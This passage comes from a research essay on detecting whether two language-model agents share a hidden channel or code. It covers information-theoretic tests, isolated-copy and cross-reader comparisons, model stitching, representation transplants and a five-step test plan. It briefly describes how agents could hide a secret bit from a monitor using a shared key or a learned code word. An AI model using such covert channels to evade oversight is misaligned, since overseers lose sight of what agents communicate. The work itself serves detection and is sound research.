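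The argument also limits how well the agents can predict each other. A's hidden state depends only on A's private context and the transcript, so it cannot predict B's next message better than an ideal forecast from the transcript alone, however good A's model of B is. If it does, something outside the transcript links the agents.

That link can be information the agents shared before the conversation. Suppose both agents' instructions contain the same random key, 0 or 1. A adds the key to the secret bit and sends 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The message looks random to anyone without the key, so I(S;T) is zero, but B uses the key to recover the bit, so I(S;B|T) is 1 bit. A positive result can therefore come from an unlogged channel, shared private information or an incomplete log. The log must also exclude anything that depends on B's choice, such as the client's verdict on the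 poster.

A code stored in the networks' weights gives a different result. Suppose training has led both models to always use "lemon" as a hint for red. Anyone who compared enough transcripts with the coin tosses could learn this code. The transcript therefore determines the colour, and I(S;B|T) is zero, although a newcomer who read a single conversation would miss the hint.

### Other readers of the same conversation

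To detect such a code, the researcher can show the conversation to other models. An isolated copy of B should receive B's complete log, including its private instructions, on a machine that shares nothing with the original. If the copy chooses as well as B did, B needed no unlogged channel. If B chose correctly 80% of the time and the copy only 50%, B used information that the log doesn't contain.

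A different model then reads the same log. If it does as well as B, an ordinary reader could understand the hints. If it does worse, it may lack the code, or it may just be a weaker model. Comparing two senders removes this ambiguity. Suppose B and another reader, D, both read messages from A and from another sender, C:

| | B chooses correctly | D chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from A | 90% | 70% |
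| Messages from C | 75% | 75% |

B does 20 percentage points better than D with A's messages, but no better than D with C's. B's general ability cannot explain this, since it would help with both senders. The advantage could come from a code that A and B share, from B's familiarity with A's style, or from B's ability to predict A by using what B itself would write as a guide. Two copies of one model might do well for any of these reasons.

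An outside model can also provide a baseline for mutual prediction. The researcher trains a probe to predict B's next message from A's hidden state, and compares its accuracy with that of an outside model that predicts the message from the transcript. If the probe does better, the outside model may have missed useful information in the transcript, as any real model does to some extent. This is less likely if the outside model is strong and has trained on many of B's conversations. If the outside model matches the probe, A's prediction requires no special connection to B.

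### Why outputs cannot identify a code

None of these tests shows how either network encodes colour. If we stretch any network's hidden states along one direction and reverse the stretch before the next layer, its output probabilities stay the same for every input, so it passes or fails every test of outputs as before. But the geometry of its hidden states changes. For example, if "cat" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "lorry" at (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog". After a fourfold stretch along the first axis, "dog" is at (4, 0) and the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "lorry".

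A common reply is that nobody trains such contrived networks and that realistic architectures and training leave far fewer possibilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examined how far this is true. They studied models that compute

p(y|x) proportional to exp( f(x) · g(y) ),

where f(x) is the final hidden state for input x and g(y) is a vector for each possible output y. Many language models have this form.

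An earlier theorem partly supports the reply. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their final hidden states are related by an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch the space unevenly, so the nearest neighbours can still differ.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are nearly but not exactly the same. In their construction, each label has a cluster of hidden states and an output vector that points towards it. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so labels that are neighbours in one model are far apart in the other. As the output vectors get longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same label for each input, and differences among the unlikely labels barely affect how much the outputs differ.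 When the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Linear similarity between the hidden states stayed near 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the final hidden state to two numbers. In one run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can differ internally, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs can, because the output divergence between these two was about 1.1, which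 is not small.

Another experiment supports the reply. Nielsen and colleagues trained up to 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points on a plane. Wider networks had more similar hidden states. Their outputs were also more similar, as measured by a new distance that compares the log-probabilities of every label, including unlikely ones. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small enough distance guarantees similar final representations. For a hidden state of M numbers, the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for Llama-3-8B, where M = 4,096. Even the CIFAR-10 models, with M = 2, were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. Such a distance is very hard to measure from sampled text, because a token with a probability of one in a million almost never appears.

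The reply therefore gives a reason to expect similar internal representations in some large networks, but that reason depends on knowing how the networks were built and trained. An output statistic still can't test for the similarity. The theory also covers only the final layer, and nobody has comparable results for earlier layers.

### Model stitching

A researcher with access to hidden states can start by comparing the systems' hidden states on the same inputs, using the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues recommend. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) notes that similarity scores such as CKA ignore how a network uses its hidden states. It cites work in which such scores failed to reflect changes that strongly affected performance and changed with differences that had no effect.

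Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's hidden states. The researcher runs an input through the early layers of network A, converts the result with a small trained map and feeds it into the later layers of network B. The weights of both networks stay fixed. If the combined network performs well, B's later layers can use what A's early layers computed.

Successful stitching is weak evidence of a common representation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together models that had learned to rely on very different features. They also stitched models trained on other tasks and other types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. The map probably explains much of this success, because if noise comes in ten clusters, one for each digit, the map only needs to send each cluster to a place that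 B's later layers treat as the right digit.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) defends a modified version of the method. It attributes the failure to standard stitching ignoring invariances, the changes in an input that a network disregards. For example, two classifiers may label the same photographs correctly even though one disregards colour and the other disregards shape. The paper also argues that training the map on the final outputs is too lenient, because the map can exploit quirks in B's decisions. Training it to reproduce B's hidden states at the join can be too strict, because this penalises differences that B's later layers ignore. The paper proposes training the map so that activity in B's later layers, up to the last one before the output, resembles B's normal activity.

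*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler control: stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the map has learned. If A reaches 90% accuracy through the map and the random network reaches 85%, A's training accounts for little of the success. The paper also uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to bound the stitching error.

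### Transplanting part of a hidden state

Stitching replaces B's whole hidden state, but a more precise test replaces only the part that should carry a particular piece of information. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to count between 1 and 20 object tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. If A has seen seven objects and B has seen four, moving only the count from A to B should make B produce seven response tokens.

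The method learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that gathers the relevant activity into a few dimensions. The altered hidden state of B is

h′ = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ],

where D selects the dimensions to transfer and I − D keeps the rest of B's own state. Grant trains the rotations on some transfers and tests them on others, in both directions. The score is the share of cases in which the receiving network behaves as the transferred information requires.

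This addresses several of Grant's objections to stitching, which works in only one direction and can use activity in A that has no effect on A's behaviour. The rotations also preserve relative distances, because the only stretching they allow is one overall scale for each network. A successful transfer is therefore better evidence of similar geometry than success with an arbitrary linear map, though B may respond correctly despite some mismatch.

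Grant reports that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. Grant's method also revealed differences between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tuned to be toxic and non-toxic. These experiments compare networks that work separately, and nobody appears to have used the method on two language models in conversation.

Researchers who use a transplant in a conversation should also rule out mutual prediction. A direction in A's hidden state that separates "red" from "blue" conversations might encode the client's favourite colour or A's forecast of B's choice. These usually match, so to separate them, the researcher can tell both agents that B will choose the opposite of the client's favourite. The direction's activity will still follow the client's colour if that is what it encodes, but will reverse if it encodes the forecast.

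Removing the direction is a useful further test because it shows whether an agent uses the information. As with the chaser agents, the effect should be compared with that of removing other directions that matter about as much to the agent's other behaviour. If B performs badly after the removal, this shows that B needed the information but doesn't show that A encodes it in the same way.

### A worked test plan

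The following plan tests two open models, A and B, from different developers, on the poster task. A's instructions forbid it to name a colour, so it can only hint at one. The researcher fixes all choices in advance and runs five tests at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

1. Test for influence. Run 800 separate conversations of eight messages, with a new coin toss for each, and give B the same brief every time. If no information about the toss reaches B, each choice matches the coin with probability one half, even if B always prefers red. The coin therefore provides an exact null, with no need for surrogate data. Conclude that A influences B if there are at least 437 matches or at most 363. A true match rate of 60%, or 0.029 bits, would pass more than 99% of the time, but a rate of 55% would pass only about 60% of the time.

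2. Test for an unlogged channel. Give each conversation's log to an isolated copy of B with a new random seed, and keep only the conversations in which exactly one of the two chose correctly. If the log is complete, either is equally likely to be the correct one. If B is right 60% of the time and the copy 50%, about 400 conversations will remain, and B should be right in about 240 of them. With 400 remaining, the threshold is 227, which B would reach about 92% of the time.

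3. Test for a link specific to the pair. Let A and another sender, C, each hold 800 further conversations with the same neutral model. Isolated copies of B and another reader, D, then choose a colour from each log. For each conversation, score 1 if only B is right, −1 if only D is right and 0 otherwise. Compare the average score for A's conversations with that for C's, and shuffle the senders' labels 999 times to obtain the null. This can detect a difference of about 14 percentage points with 90% power.

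4. Compare hidden states on matched inputs. Give A and B the same 1,024 texts, none of them from the conversations. Measure the overlap in ten nearest neighbours for the best pair of layers, and calibrate it with 999 shuffles of the texts, as Gröger and colleagues did. The test passes if no more than nine shuffles match or exceed the real score. Most pairs of capable language models would probably pass, so the researcher should also report scores for several other pairs.

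5. Transplant the colour direction. Use 400 of the original conversations to find the average difference between A's hidden states in "red" and "blue" conversations, and to choose the layers. Confirm that adding this difference makes A itself more likely to answer "red" when asked for the client's colour, and that it still follows the coin when A expects B to choose the opposite. Fit a rotation and one overall scale from A to B on general texts that never mention colours. Then add the converted direction to an isolated copy of B as it reads the other 400 logs, and measure the average change in its log-odds of choosing red. For the null, convert 999 random directions of the same length, drawn to vary as A's real hidden states do. The test passes if no more than nine have an equal or larger effect and if a version of A with random weights fails the same procedure.

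In test 5, the researcher fits the map on texts without colours because the training data must not contain what transfers, as with subliminal learning. If the researcher fitted it on the poster conversations, the map could learn to connect A's "red" with B's "red" no matter how differently the two networks encode the colour.

The researcher should check test 2 first. If it passes, the researcher should find the missing channel or the gap in the log, then repeat test 1. If test 1 passes and test 2 does not, the evidence supports influence through the messages. This could be direct response or mutual prediction, and neither requires a common code. A pass on test 3 adds evidence that B understands A better than general ability would explain. The researcher should claim a shared representation of colour only if tests 4 and 5 both pass, whatever the result of test 1. Even then, the conversations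 cannot have made the two networks' weights more alike, because the weights stayed fixed.
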